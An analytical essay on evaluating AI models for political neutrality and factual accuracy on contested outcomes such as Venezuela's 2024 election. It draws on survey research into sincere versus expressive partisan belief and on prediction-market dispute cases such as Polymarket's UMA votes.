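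The memorandum has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

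Agencies must request from every vendor an acceptable use policy, technical documentation such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask how the vendor trained the model to be factual, how the model's standing instructions deal with contradictory information, and how the model performed in tests for bias. The memorandum gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless the Office extends them.

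Vought did not choose a test, set a pass mark or say who should grade the answers. He also did not say which information counts as reliable, and that omission matters most for a contested outcome. Two officials could both cite the truth-seeking principle and still expect different answers about Venezuela's election. One who considers the electoral council reliable would see contradictory information and expect the model to express uncertainty, while one who considers it unreliable would expect the model to say that González got more votes.

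The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memorandum into a contract clause. Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions "where feasible", though the clause also sets no pass mark. They must check every year that the system still complies, and the department may withhold payment if they fail to fix a material breach.

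Its definition of neutrality is broader than Vought's. A system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. A model disfavours the viewpoint that the Venezuelan tally sheets are fake if it consistently treats them as genuine. The same clause also requires factual, accurate answers, but sets no priority between the two duties when they conflict.

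### The problem of false balance

Critics of even-handedness tests worry that they reward false balance, which means giving a baseless claim the same standing as a well-supported one. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for two essays, one making the best case that González got the most votes and the other that Maduro did. Under Anthropic's measure, the evidence should be similarly strong in both. The first essay can draw on the tally sheets, while the second has to rely largely on the council's claim that he won. An honest model would write two unequal essays and could score lower than a model that invented evidence for Maduro.

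The same doubt applies to some of the unevenness in the study of 16 languages. An AI judge rated models as hedging more when they argued against a position than when they argued for it. On climate change, the extra hedging could be political bias or a fair reflection of the science. Amayuelas and colleagues did not grade whether any position was correct, so their results cannot show which it was.

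Developers reply that they never meant to demand balance on matters of fact. OpenAI faults one-sided coverage only "where multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and its graders do not penalise a model for factual disagreement with a user. Anthropic wants its models to be accurate on every subject and to present several perspectives where experts or the public lack a consensus on factual or moral questions. This answer is sufficient for the shape of the Earth, but somebody still has to decide whether the government's version of the Venezuelan count is a legitimate viewpoint. Evaluators turned to grading conduct to avoid that decision.

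A better reply is to test whether a model applies the same standard to both sides, rather than whether its conclusions are equally favourable to them. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 61 scenarios of alleged crimes in international conflicts. Each model received every scenario twice, with changes only to which country was the aggressor and which was the target. The facts were otherwise identical, so they could not justify treating the countries differently. An AI judge scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for differences in areas such as wording, legal standards and the assignment of blame.

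All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional countries and real ones with no recent dispute. The gap ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points. The comparison with uncontroversial countries was essential because just rewording a prompt's opening sentence also produced sizeable differences. For some models, much of the gap came from refusing the task, or rejecting the story as untrue, for only one of the two countries.

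Evaluators could adapt this design to elections. They might invent a country whose electoral council withholds the detailed results while the opposition publishes tally sheets from 80% of polling stations, then give a model the story twice, once with a left-wing government and once with a right-wing one. The model would be applying a double standard if it treated the tally sheets as credible in only one version. It would pass if it firmly treated them as credible in both, so the test would not reward false balance. However, it could also pass by accepting the electoral council's claims both times, because the test would rule out favouritism but not bad judgment.

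Evaluators can also penalise needless hedging. Peters and colleagues did this, and could tell which hedges were needless because they had written or altered the evidence themselves. Without that control, the verdict depends heavily on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of responses that Claude failed, in which one response did little more than say that the issue was complex and that people saw it differently.

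Asking users to judge would probably make hedging more attractive. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in some popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. That is useful to know for policy questions, but someone who sincerely believes that Maduro won may see a slant in any answer that says the tally sheets are genuine. A developer who trained a model to avoid such complaints could end up with one that never says they are.

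Model A's forecasts of 0.5 raise the same difficulty in numerical form. A forecast of 0.5 is sensible for all ten disputes if the evidence in each is finely balanced, but if tally sheets or court records all but settle several of them, 0.5 is as uninformative for those as calling the issue complex. The evaluator has to weigh the evidence in each dispute to tell which is the case.

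## How much factual disagreement between political camps is sincere

A Venezuelan who says that Maduro got the most votes in the disputed election may believe it, or may say it out of loyalty while believing otherwise. If many of the people judging an outcome misreport their beliefs, paying them to be accurate should bring the camps' answers closer together and make a single truth easier to estimate. If they are sincere, payment won't help, and the evaluator still has to pick an authority, keep both answers or leave the question out. Payment also won't help if the camps use a word such as "invasion" differently, though a clearer definition might.

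Political scientists call deliberate misreporting of this kind expressive responding. Malka and Adelman (2022) point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that the term covers only people who say something they don't believe in order to support their side. Someone who believes their candidate won is sincere, even if they enjoy saying so.

### What happens when accuracy pays

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports on surveys of nationally representative samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008. Each survey included five questions on economic facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Randomly chosen respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. A short time limit made it hard to look up answers.

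The researchers called an error congenial if it favored the respondent's party. George W. Bush was president at the time, so a Republican who underestimated unemployment made a congenial error, as did a Democrat who overestimated it. Unpaid partisans made congenial errors on 39.6% of questions and uncongenial ones on 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 points. Among paid partisans, the bias was 6.1 points.

In 2008 another group received no money but read a message saying that accurate answers were really important. This group's bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the paid group and 9.9 for people who got neither. Half of all 2008 respondents saw questions that mentioned Bush by name. For them, money and the message had only about half as much effect, too little to distinguish from chance.

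Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, scored answers from 0 to 1 by how much they favoured the Republicans, then compared the average scores of the two parties' supporters. Malka and Adelman report the results of two experiments. In one, the gap between the parties fell from 11.8% of the scale to 5.3% when each correct answer earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, while an appeal for accuracy made no significant difference. In the other, paying for correct answers reduced the gap from 14.5% to 5.8%, and paying for "don't know" as well reduced it to 2.8%.

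The scoring of "don't know" answers could alone account for the extra reduction in that last figure. Close to half the people who could earn money by saying "don't know" did so, and the researchers gave all of those answers the same neutral score. If half of each party moves to one neutral score and everyone else answers as before, a gap of 5.8% falls to 2.9%.

The experiment shows that many partisans will admit to being unsure when they are paid to, but their original answers may still have been sincere guesses. Someone who is 40% sure of an answer, and less sure of every other, would give it as an honest best guess. If the same person were offered 50 cents for saying "don't know" or a dollar for a correct answer, they would earn more on average by saying "don't know".

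Payment also did little to improve accuracy. Bullock and colleagues found no increase, and in the surveys by Prior and colleagues correct answers rose only from 32.3% to 36.5%. Paying judges may therefore produce an answer key that the camps dispute less but that is hardly more accurate.

### More divisive questions

These experiments asked about subjects such as the exact size of the federal debt, which few people argue about, and the partisan gaps were small even without payment. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) asked about subjects that divide the parties much more, including climate change and the claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Respondents could read a news report from a source of their choice before answering, and some were paid 50 cents for each correct answer. Without payment, most of the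 gaps were between 30 and 50 percentage points. Payment reduced them by about a third on average, so a gap of 40 points would still be about 27.

Fifty cents may be too little to make a loyal partisan contradict the party. Peterson said in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) that gaps might shrink more on subjects where being wrong has more serious consequences. The pandemic was a test of this, since a mistaken belief about COVID-19 could endanger the person who held it. For *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, Peterson and Iyengar surveyed 1,447 partisans in July 2020 and paid some of them 25 cents or $1 for each correct answer. The smaller payment raised accuracy by one percentage point and the larger by three. Democrats and Republicans were about as far apart on the virus as on immigration or gun control.

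Payment had a much larger effect on forecasts of inflation. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans in September 2024 and March 2025 how much prices would rise over the following year. Among people whose pay didn't depend on accuracy, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% to 11.62% after Donald Trump replaced a Democratic president, while Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. Other respondents could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their forecast was close to the official figure. This incentive reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%, and the remaining difference between their averages was not significant.

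| Study | Subject | Fall in the partisan gap with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues | Economic statistics | 47% |
| Bullock and colleagues | Facts with mild partisan gaps | 55% and 60% |
| Rholes and Wabitsch | Inflation forecasts | About 70% |
| Peterson and Iyengar | Climate change, voter fraud and similar subjects | About 33% |
| *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* | COVID-19 | No clear fall |

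The studies measured the gap in different ways, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. The results for inflation, a major issue in the 2024 election, show that people aren't always more sincere about divisive subjects than about dull ones. Whether a question asks for a forecast doesn't explain the differences in sincerity either. Malka and Adelman describe an April 2020 survey in which payment did not narrow the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts of that month's COVID-19 cases. An evaluator therefore has to test each subject separately.

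### What payment cannot separate

Paying respondents for correct answers gives them a reason to choose the answer they expect the payer to mark as correct, even if they don't believe it. A government supporter might be 90% sure that Maduro won but expect an American researcher to mark that answer wrong. The supporter would then say "González" while still believing that Maduro won. Naming a source in a forecasting question creates the same incentive. Respondents in the inflation experiment knew that an official figure would determine their pay, so even those who distrusted official statistics had a reason to predict that figure.

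Malka and Adelman describe a study by Schaffner and Luks, who showed people unlabelled pictures of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Trump's in 2017 and asked which crowd was larger. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Trump voters chose the wrong picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Some of those Trump voters had presumably recognised the pictures and chose the wrong one to support their side. The other 85% of Trump voters did not choose the wrong picture, even though there was no penalty for doing so.

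A respondent may also have no belief to misreport. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, note that people often construct their answers on the spot. A Democrat who has never looked up the unemployment rate may guess that it is probably high because a Republican is president. The guess is poorly reasoned but sincere. Payment could make the same person think harder and answer differently, which would look to the experimenter as if the person had stopped lying.

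Paying a panel as a group may weaken the incentive to answer accurately. In an experiment by Robbett and Matthews, some participants earned money if their own answer was correct, while others voted and earned money only if the majority was correct. The partisan gap was about 5 percentage points among those answering alone and 13 among the voters. A single vote rarely changes the result, so voters give up almost no expected earnings by siding with their party. An evaluator who wants accurate judges should therefore pay each judge for the accuracy of their own answers, even if a majority vote decides the label.

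### Betting on election fraud

In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) studied a dispute much more like Venezuela's. They tested whether Republicans who said fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election believed it. Paying respondents for the "correct" answer would have been useless because they and the researchers trusted different authorities. Graham and Yair instead let them bet on predictions that depended on the fraud claim.

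In late November 2020, Trump's allies were saying that evidence of fraud would keep him in office. Graham and Yair asked people who they expected to be president on 21 January, and 26.6% of Republicans said Trump. The same people then chose between two tickets for a $100 draw, one valid only if Trump was president that day and the other only if Joe Biden was. Only 20.9% of Republicans chose the Trump ticket, so about a fifth of those who had predicted he would stay in office apparently didn't expect it. The following July, amid rumours that Trump would return to the presidency by the end of August, 14.9% of Republicans with no money at stake predicted it and 14.5% of a separate group bet on it.

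Both camps could accept how these bets would resolve, but the bets tested only part of the belief. In the July survey, 55% of Republicans who were asked directly agreed that Biden had won only because of fraud. Most of them evidently did not expect Trump to be reinstated, so their choice of ticket is weak evidence of whether they sincerely believed there was fraud. The stakes were also tiny, since a correct ticket was worth about ten cents on average if one person won each draw.

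Graham and Yair tested the fraud claim itself with a list experiment, which lets people express a view without revealing that they personally hold it. One group saw four statements about the election, such as "I did not know where to vote", and reported only how many they agreed with. Another group saw the same four plus "Joe Biden only won the election due to voter fraud". The first group agreed with 1.17 statements on average and the second with 1.46, which implies that about 28% of all respondents agreed with the added statement.

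The list experiment estimated that 52.7% of Republicans believed the claim, close to the 55% who agreed with it when asked directly. But the difference has a standard error of 5 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 12 points. The list experiment alone therefore cannot rule out that a fifth of the Republicans who endorsed the claim were insincere.

Other tests gave similar results. Asking people to be honest did not significantly change Republicans' answers, and neither did first letting them say that electing Biden was the wrong decision. *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), the final version of the study, adds a third appeal for honesty and reaches the same conclusion. All the surveys drew on the same online pool of paid volunteers rather than a representative sample, so anything unusual about those people could have affected every test.

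*Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from Northwestern's CCPP, describes another test for insincerity. Erik Nisbet and two colleagues surveyed people eight times during and after the 2020 election and included false claims they had made up. Partisans who were only cheering for their side should claim to believe inventions that hurt the other side more often than similar ones that hurt their own. People tended to say they believed the two kinds at similar rates, which suggests that their answers were mostly sincere.

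People who answered sincerely were not always certain. About half the Republicans who endorsed the fraud claim said that fraud had "definitely" decided the election, and the rest said "probably". When Graham and Yair asked again later that month on a scale from 0 to 1, the first group averaged 0.91 and the second 0.63. A yes-or-no label would not distinguish the two groups. Evaluators would learn more by asking judges for probabilities, since someone at 0.63 may be open to further evidence.

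### Agreement among fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers have a stronger reason than survey respondents to be accurate, because their reputations depend on the verdicts they publish. If they often disagree, the cause is more likely to lie in the claims themselves than in insincerity.

Lim (2018), in *Checking How Fact-checkers Check*, compared two American services, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two seldom checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the middle of the scale, which PolitiFact labels "Half True" or "Mostly False". Lim suggests that these statements are hard to rate because politicians choose ambiguous language.

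A larger comparison found much more agreement. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers*, collected more than 22,000 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes, a website that investigates rumours, and found 749 claims that both had checked. After adjusting for minor differences in the ratings, they found only one conflicting verdict. That adjustment matters because it removes the kind of borderline disagreement that Lim counted.

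*Cross-checking Journalistic Fact-checkers* (Markowitz et al., 2023) compared the *Washington Post*'s and PolitiFact's verdicts on statements by Trump. The two services agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was false. An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no answer can therefore rely on fact-checkers more than one who needs a rating on a six-point scale. Most of the statements had already struck someone as suspicious, so the results may overstate agreement on ordinary political claims.

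Uscinski and Butler (2013) argue in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that fact-checkers are too confident, treating political facts as unambiguous when they are often open to interpretation. For example, a fact-checker may give one rating to a sentence that contains several claims, or rate a prediction as true or false before anyone knows the outcome. Rating predictions this early would invalidate a forecasting test. Uscinski and Butler conclude that fact-checkers end up treating reasonable political disagreements as lies.

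Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler had relied on anecdotes and included news organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented evidence that the main fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent with each other. Uscinski answered that agreement does not make a verdict correct.

Fact-checkers' verdicts on clear claims are probably not arbitrary, since Amazeen's evidence shows that they match more often than arbitrary verdicts would. But fact-checkers read the same official statistics and consult many of the same experts, so they could share an error, as V-Dem's country experts could. Uscinski and Butler are also right to object to compound sentences, a problem question writers can address by asking about one claim at a time.

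### Annotators' politics

Much of the research on political differences between annotators concerns offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2022) asked a politically varied group of Americans to rate how toxic social media posts were. More conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs showed the same pattern.

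Annotators who divide over toxicity may not divide in the same way over a vote count because, unlike toxicity, a vote count has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values.

Politics does affect judgments of fact, though. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, studied early users of Birdwatch, which became Community Notes. The users' politics was a much better predictor than a post's content of whether they would call the post misleading. They more often challenged posts by people from the other party. Because they chose which posts to judge, part of the pattern may come from looking for opponents' mistakes rather than from judging the same claim differently. An evaluator can remove that part by assigning claims to judges at random.

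Hu and Collier (2024) found in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that political and demographic characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in annotations across existing datasets on subjective tasks. Most disagreement in those datasets was therefore between people with similar backgrounds. Camp membership probably explains more when parties have taken opposing positions on a specific fact, as they did over the 2020 election.

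### Which approach suits which dispute

We can learn little from this research about disputes caused by missing evidence. The payment experiments mostly used questions with published answers, and paying Venezuelans for correct answers could not have revealed the results that their electoral council withheld. In such disputes, evaluators have to wait for the evidence or accept an uncertain label.

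The research on election fraud is the best guide to disputes in which the camps trust different authorities. It suggests that most people who reject a vote count are sincere, so better incentives would not make the statistical search for one truth work. Fixing a source in advance works better, because both camps can agree on what the source announced. Bridging is also more useful than it would be if most denial were insincere, because it is informative when sincere believers admit something that hurts their side. The payment results favour the statistical approach only for less contested facts, such as economic statistics, where a small reward or a request for accuracy removes much of the partisan bias.

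Fact-checkers' disagreements over borderline claims are mostly about unclear wording, which is a reason to write precise criteria before anyone makes a forecast. The toxicity studies concern words that carry value judgments, and the case for using a soft label is strongest for such words.

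## Whether any judge can be trusted with a contested outcome

Most people who reject an election result seem to do so sincerely, so somebody still has to rule on what happened. On prediction markets, a staff member or a vote decides, and some people would now use a language model instead. Andrew Hall, writing for a16z crypto, says traders need a judge that is hard to manipulate, usually right, open about its method before anyone bets, and visibly neutral between the parties. An evaluator who uses these rulings to grade AI predictions needs much the same.

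### Exchange staff

Kalshi uses its own employees to judge outcomes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes an operations team that checks each outcome against sources named beforehand, such as official statistics, and passes ambiguous cases to an Outcome Review Committee. Traders know which company made the decision, and because Kalshi is a registered exchange, its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, can demand an explanation. But outsiders have to trust a single firm that earns money from the traders whose bets it settles.

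Bringing in judges from outside the exchange doesn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest, because the people who know enough to judge often have money in the market. Hall gives the example of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has happened, and critics accuse them of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent rulings.

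Polymarket handed its disputes to UMA, a network of cryptocurrency holders, in 2022. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, gives a legal reason for the move: it strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the CFTC's reach. Evaluators therefore can't assume that Polymarket chose token holders as the most accurate judges available.

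### How UMA settles a dispute

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, a deposit that they can lose if the answer is wrong.
2. For a set period, between two hours and two days, anyone can challenge the proposal by putting up money of their own. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. On Polymarket, a first challenge normally leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote.
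4. Holders of the UMA token submit sealed votes and then reveal them. A vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it, and the process takes two to four days.
5. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to voters on the winning side.

Polymarket was still using this process in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a contract that reached the last stage after users had challenged two proposed "Yes" answers. Most questions never reach this expensive stage. According to Kota, about 1.5% of UMA proposals draw a challenge.

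### Why voters predict each other's votes

The penalties reward voters for agreeing with the majority. Suppose a voter gains g tokens by siding with the winners and loses l tokens by siding with the losers, and thinks "Yes" will win with probability r. Voting "Yes" instead of "No" changes the voter's expected payoff by

(2r − 1)(g + l),

which is positive whenever r is above one half. The voter's own opinion about the event appears nowhere in the formula. Someone who is 95% sure that the right answer is "No", but sees a 70% chance that "Yes" will win, expects to lose tokens by voting "No".

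Alexander, in *Mantic Monday*, calls this kind of vote a Keynesian beauty contest, after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Voters can still settle on the truth, because they need an obvious answer to converge on, called a Schelling point, and the correct answer is usually the most obvious one. If Brazil beats Japan at football, every voter knows the score and knows that the others know it. An attacker who buys tokens to vote for the wrong team will probably lose them to people who vote for the right one.

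When an outcome is contested, voters might converge on an answer based on the literal wording, an earlier ruling on similar facts, a statement by Polymarket, or how they expect the largest holders to vote. Any of these answers pays as well as the truth if enough voters choose it, just as Ana and Ben could profit under peer prediction by always saying yes.

Token holders also have a long-term reason to be honest, because the token loses value if people stop trusting the votes. But all holders share that loss, so a voter can gain more from a winning bet than they lose on their tokens. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, UMA tokens were worth a total of about $95 million during that 2025 dispute. Suppose a bad ruling would reduce that value by 5%, or $4.75 million. A voter with 2% of the tokens would lose $95,000 but still profit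 if the ruling won them a bet worth $200,000.

The same article compares the $95 million with the $242 million traded on the suit market. That comparison makes an attack look more profitable than it would be, because trading volume counts every resale of a contract and the winners collect much less. Still, UMA's security depends on buying enough votes costing more than anyone could gain, and it is not obvious that this holds with markets this large.

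### Zelensky's suit

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, wears military-style clothes. In February 2025 he told a reporter that he would wear a suit when the war was over, so traders treated a bet on his clothes as a bet on peace, as Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* explains. Under the contract reproduced in Struct's *will zelenskyy wear a suit before july*, Polymarket would pay "Yes" if someone photographed or filmed him "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June and released the picture in that period. The outcome would be decided by "a consensus of credible reporting", but the rules did not define a suit. Trading in the contract reached $275 million.

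On 24 June Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and Reuters called it a suit, according to The Defiant's *polymarket caught in crossfire over zelenskyy suit bet*. Traders who had bet on "No" objected that he wore no tie and that the pieces did not match. They also had a precedent, since token holders had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. A menswear writer quoted in *Mantic Monday* thought it "meets the technical definition" but that "most people would not think of that as a suit". Voters switched sides several times before settling on "No".

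The contract named the press as its source, so the wording favored "Yes" if most outlets called the outfit a suit. However, Polymarket Guide explains that UMA voters also consider the "spirit and intent" of a market when it was created, and a black jacket at a summit did not mean that the war was over. The May ruling gave voters another reason to expect each other to vote "No". Even a forecaster who knew exactly what Zelensky would wear had to guess which of these considerations would prevail.

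Losing traders alleged manipulation. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, rejected the charge and told DL News that voters have "a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules" because they want the system to last.

### The Ukraine minerals deal

An earlier ruling, from March 2025, is much harder to defend. Traders had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's proposed minerals deal, and UMA's voters ruled "Yes". People holding "Yes" had argued that an understanding reached in February qualified. People holding "No" had pointed out that the two governments had no official agreement, and that the voters had already considered the February understanding and decided it did not count.

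Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* attributes the result to one wallet that cast about 25% of the votes. Alexander, drawing on a trader called Domer, puts more weight on timing. "Yes" holders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then flooded the discussion with their argument. Two minutes before voting ended, an employee announced that Polymarket favoured "No". Voters nearly always follow such announcements, but this time they could not switch quickly enough. Polymarket's representatives then changed their own position to "Yes", and the final vote was 99% for "Yes".

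The two accounts are compatible. The owner of a wallet with a quarter of the votes cannot produce a 99% majority alone, but can convince other voters that "Yes" will win. Once r passes one half, the penalties give those voters a reason to vote "Yes" too, whatever they think about the minerals.

Polymarket called the case "unprecedented" and refused refunds, but CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reported that Polymarket defended the voting process. In August 2025, UMA limited who can propose answers to 37 approved addresses. That should prevent some careless or opportunistic proposals, but it doesn't reduce the number of votes a large token holder has.

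If token holders nearly always vote in line with Polymarket's announcements, the company's staff effectively decide the disputes they comment on, and the vote is less independent of the exchange than it appears.

### Israel and Hezbollah

In 2026 Garrick Wilhelm, a trader in British Columbia, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government. On a strict reading, "No" should have won because Hezbollah and the Lebanese government are different parties. Other traders argued that the truce counted, presumably because Israel had been fighting Hezbollah. Yellow reports that 87% of the vote went to the second reading, and Wilhelm lost.

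People could agree on every fact about the truce and still disagree about the answer. The 87% majority is also weak evidence that the case was clear, because voters earn tokens by joining whichever side they expect to win. An evaluator who treated that majority as a measure of confidence would make the same mistake as one who treated a unanimous vote by party members as strong evidence.

### The Iran peace deal

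The dispute with the most money at stake was over whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 11:59 pm Eastern time on 15 June 2026. Chepkova (2026) reported in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* that traders had put nearly $354 million into contracts with this and other deadlines by 16 June. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* later gave a total of $479 million.

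Orrery's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 15, 2026?* (2026) reproduces the rules. A qualifying agreement had to state that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or use equivalent language. "Explicitly temporary" agreements did not count. Both countries also had to sign or formally adopt a written agreement, or both governments had to give "clear public confirmation" that they had one. The primary source was official information from the two governments, though voters could also use a consensus of credible reporting.

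The governments announced a memorandum of understanding just before the deadline. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) and Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* report these arguments:

| Point in dispute | Case for "Yes" | Case for "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Was the deal permanent? | The memorandum declares "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" | It also commits the parties to "reach a final agreement within 60 days" |
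| Was it in place by 15 June? | Trump wrote on 14 June that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's security council confirmed it | Trump signed only on 17 June, and a losing bettor claims that Iran withdrew its confirmation before the deadline |

UMA's voters ruled "Yes", which was a reasonable reading. A promise to negotiate for 60 days does not by itself make the end of the fighting "explicitly temporary". The contract also did not require a signature by the 15th if both governments had already confirmed a qualifying deal, though it is less clear whether they had. Critics cited by The Block described the ceasefire itself as lasting 60 days, which would be a stronger objection. Trump also told reporters on 17 June, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them."

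Ynetnews also cites later attacks by both sides as evidence that the ruling was wrong. The attacks have little bearing on the ruling, because the contract was about reaching a permanent agreement, which countries can later break.

Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, analysed the vote and found that seven wallets cast 50.3% of it, all for "Yes". Ynetnews concludes that seven of the 565 voters effectively decided the outcome. But The Block reported during the vote that "Yes" had more than 99% of the voting power. If both figures are right, at least (99 − 50.3)/49.7, or 98%, of the remaining voting power also backed "Yes", so it would have won without the seven wallets. However, the smaller voters may have been following the larger ones, and the totals don't show how many would have voted "No" on their own judgment.

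A model that gave the deal a 10% chance would get a Brier score of 0.81 under the ruling, instead of 0.01. Trading continued during the vote, so prices are not an independent check on the ruling.

### Voters with money on the result

A May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* analysis of blockchain records linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. According to Yellow's summary of the findings, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer in more than 300 disputes over the past year, or nearly one in five. In most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

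One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on contracts he had bet on. UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed him over allegations of market manipulation. Chepkova recounts that Scout defended the practice to the *Journal* by saying that the only alternative to "traders with a conflict of interest" was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about expertise, since few people study the exact terms of a contract unless they have money on it. But UMA could use that expertise by asking traders to submit arguments, while barring them from voting on contracts they have bet on.

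The one-in-five figure is hard to interpret. It includes any dispute in which at least one voter had a stake, even if that voter held too few tokens to affect the result. It could also be too low, because someone can bet from a second wallet that nobody has connected to them.

Bloomberg found that nine of more than 6,400 voting addresses accounted for nearly half of the voting power over three years and sided with the winners in almost every dispute, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. They may be good judges, but it is equally possible that they decide the results, since nine wallets with nearly half the votes will almost always win when they vote together.

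A Polymarket spokeswoman replied to the *Journal* that only 0.2% of contracts go to a UMA vote, and that the system "distributes resolution authority across a transparent, marketwide framework". Shayne Coplan, the company's founder, has called the process "messy" and promised to improve it. The 0.2% figure, like the 0.31% that Mahrous counted, is a poor guide to how often politics divides the judges.

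The spokeswoman's claim of transparency is fair, though. Journalists could find out who had voted on their own bets because UMA records votes on a public blockchain. Nobody outside Kalshi can run the same check on its staff, so the lack of similar findings about them is weak evidence that they are impartial.

### Committing to an AI judge in advance

Hall proposes replacing both staff and voters with a language model. Whoever creates a contract would choose an exact version of a model, the prompt it will receive and the sources it may consult, then record these choices on a blockchain. Traders could inspect these records before betting. After the event, the model would read the sources and rule on the outcome, and nobody could change the instructions.

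A model is appealing as a judge because it owns no tokens and cannot take a bribe. Hall accepts that models will make mistakes but thinks traders can allow for them if the mistakes are predictable. He published the proposal on the website of a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets and could profit if blockchain-based markets grow. That is a reason to look closely at the objections, several of which Hall raises himself.

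Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* adds that a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Graphics processors perform thousands of calculations at once, and small differences in the order the calculations finish can add up to a different answer. A losing trader could run the same model with the same prompt and get the opposite ruling.

To measure consistency, Wen and colleagues asked each of their models to settle every disputed contract three times. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the same answer all three times on 227 of the 259 contracts, Qwen Max on 249 and GPT-4o on only 166. They used the majority answer from the three runs, which reduces the inconsistency but does not eliminate it.

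Bankless describes a technical remedy from a company called EigenAI, which reports identical outputs in all 10,000 test runs. Everyone who runs the model must use the same type of processor and special software that fixes the order of the calculations. A losing trader could then verify that nobody tampered with the ruling, but the ruling could still be wrong, because a model that misreads a contract would misread it the same way every time.

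A fixed model can also reach a different answer if the web pages it reads change. A contract's creator could solve this by saving copies of the pages at the deadline, but someone might have planted a false story before then. Hall thinks that planting stories would be expensive at major outlets and feasible at smaller ones, and recommends using several independent sources. The false Russian advance at Myrnohrad appeared on a well-regarded map, so a source's reputation is not enough protection. Any contract that pays according to news reports also gives traders a motive to pressure the reporters, whether a person or a program reads the stories.

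### Agreement with a judge is not accuracy

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported how often AI resolvers agreed with UMA: 89.58% for DeepSeek V3.1, 89.19% for Qwen Max, 88.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71.43% for a version of GPT-4o designed for web search. They told the models to use only information from before the ruling.

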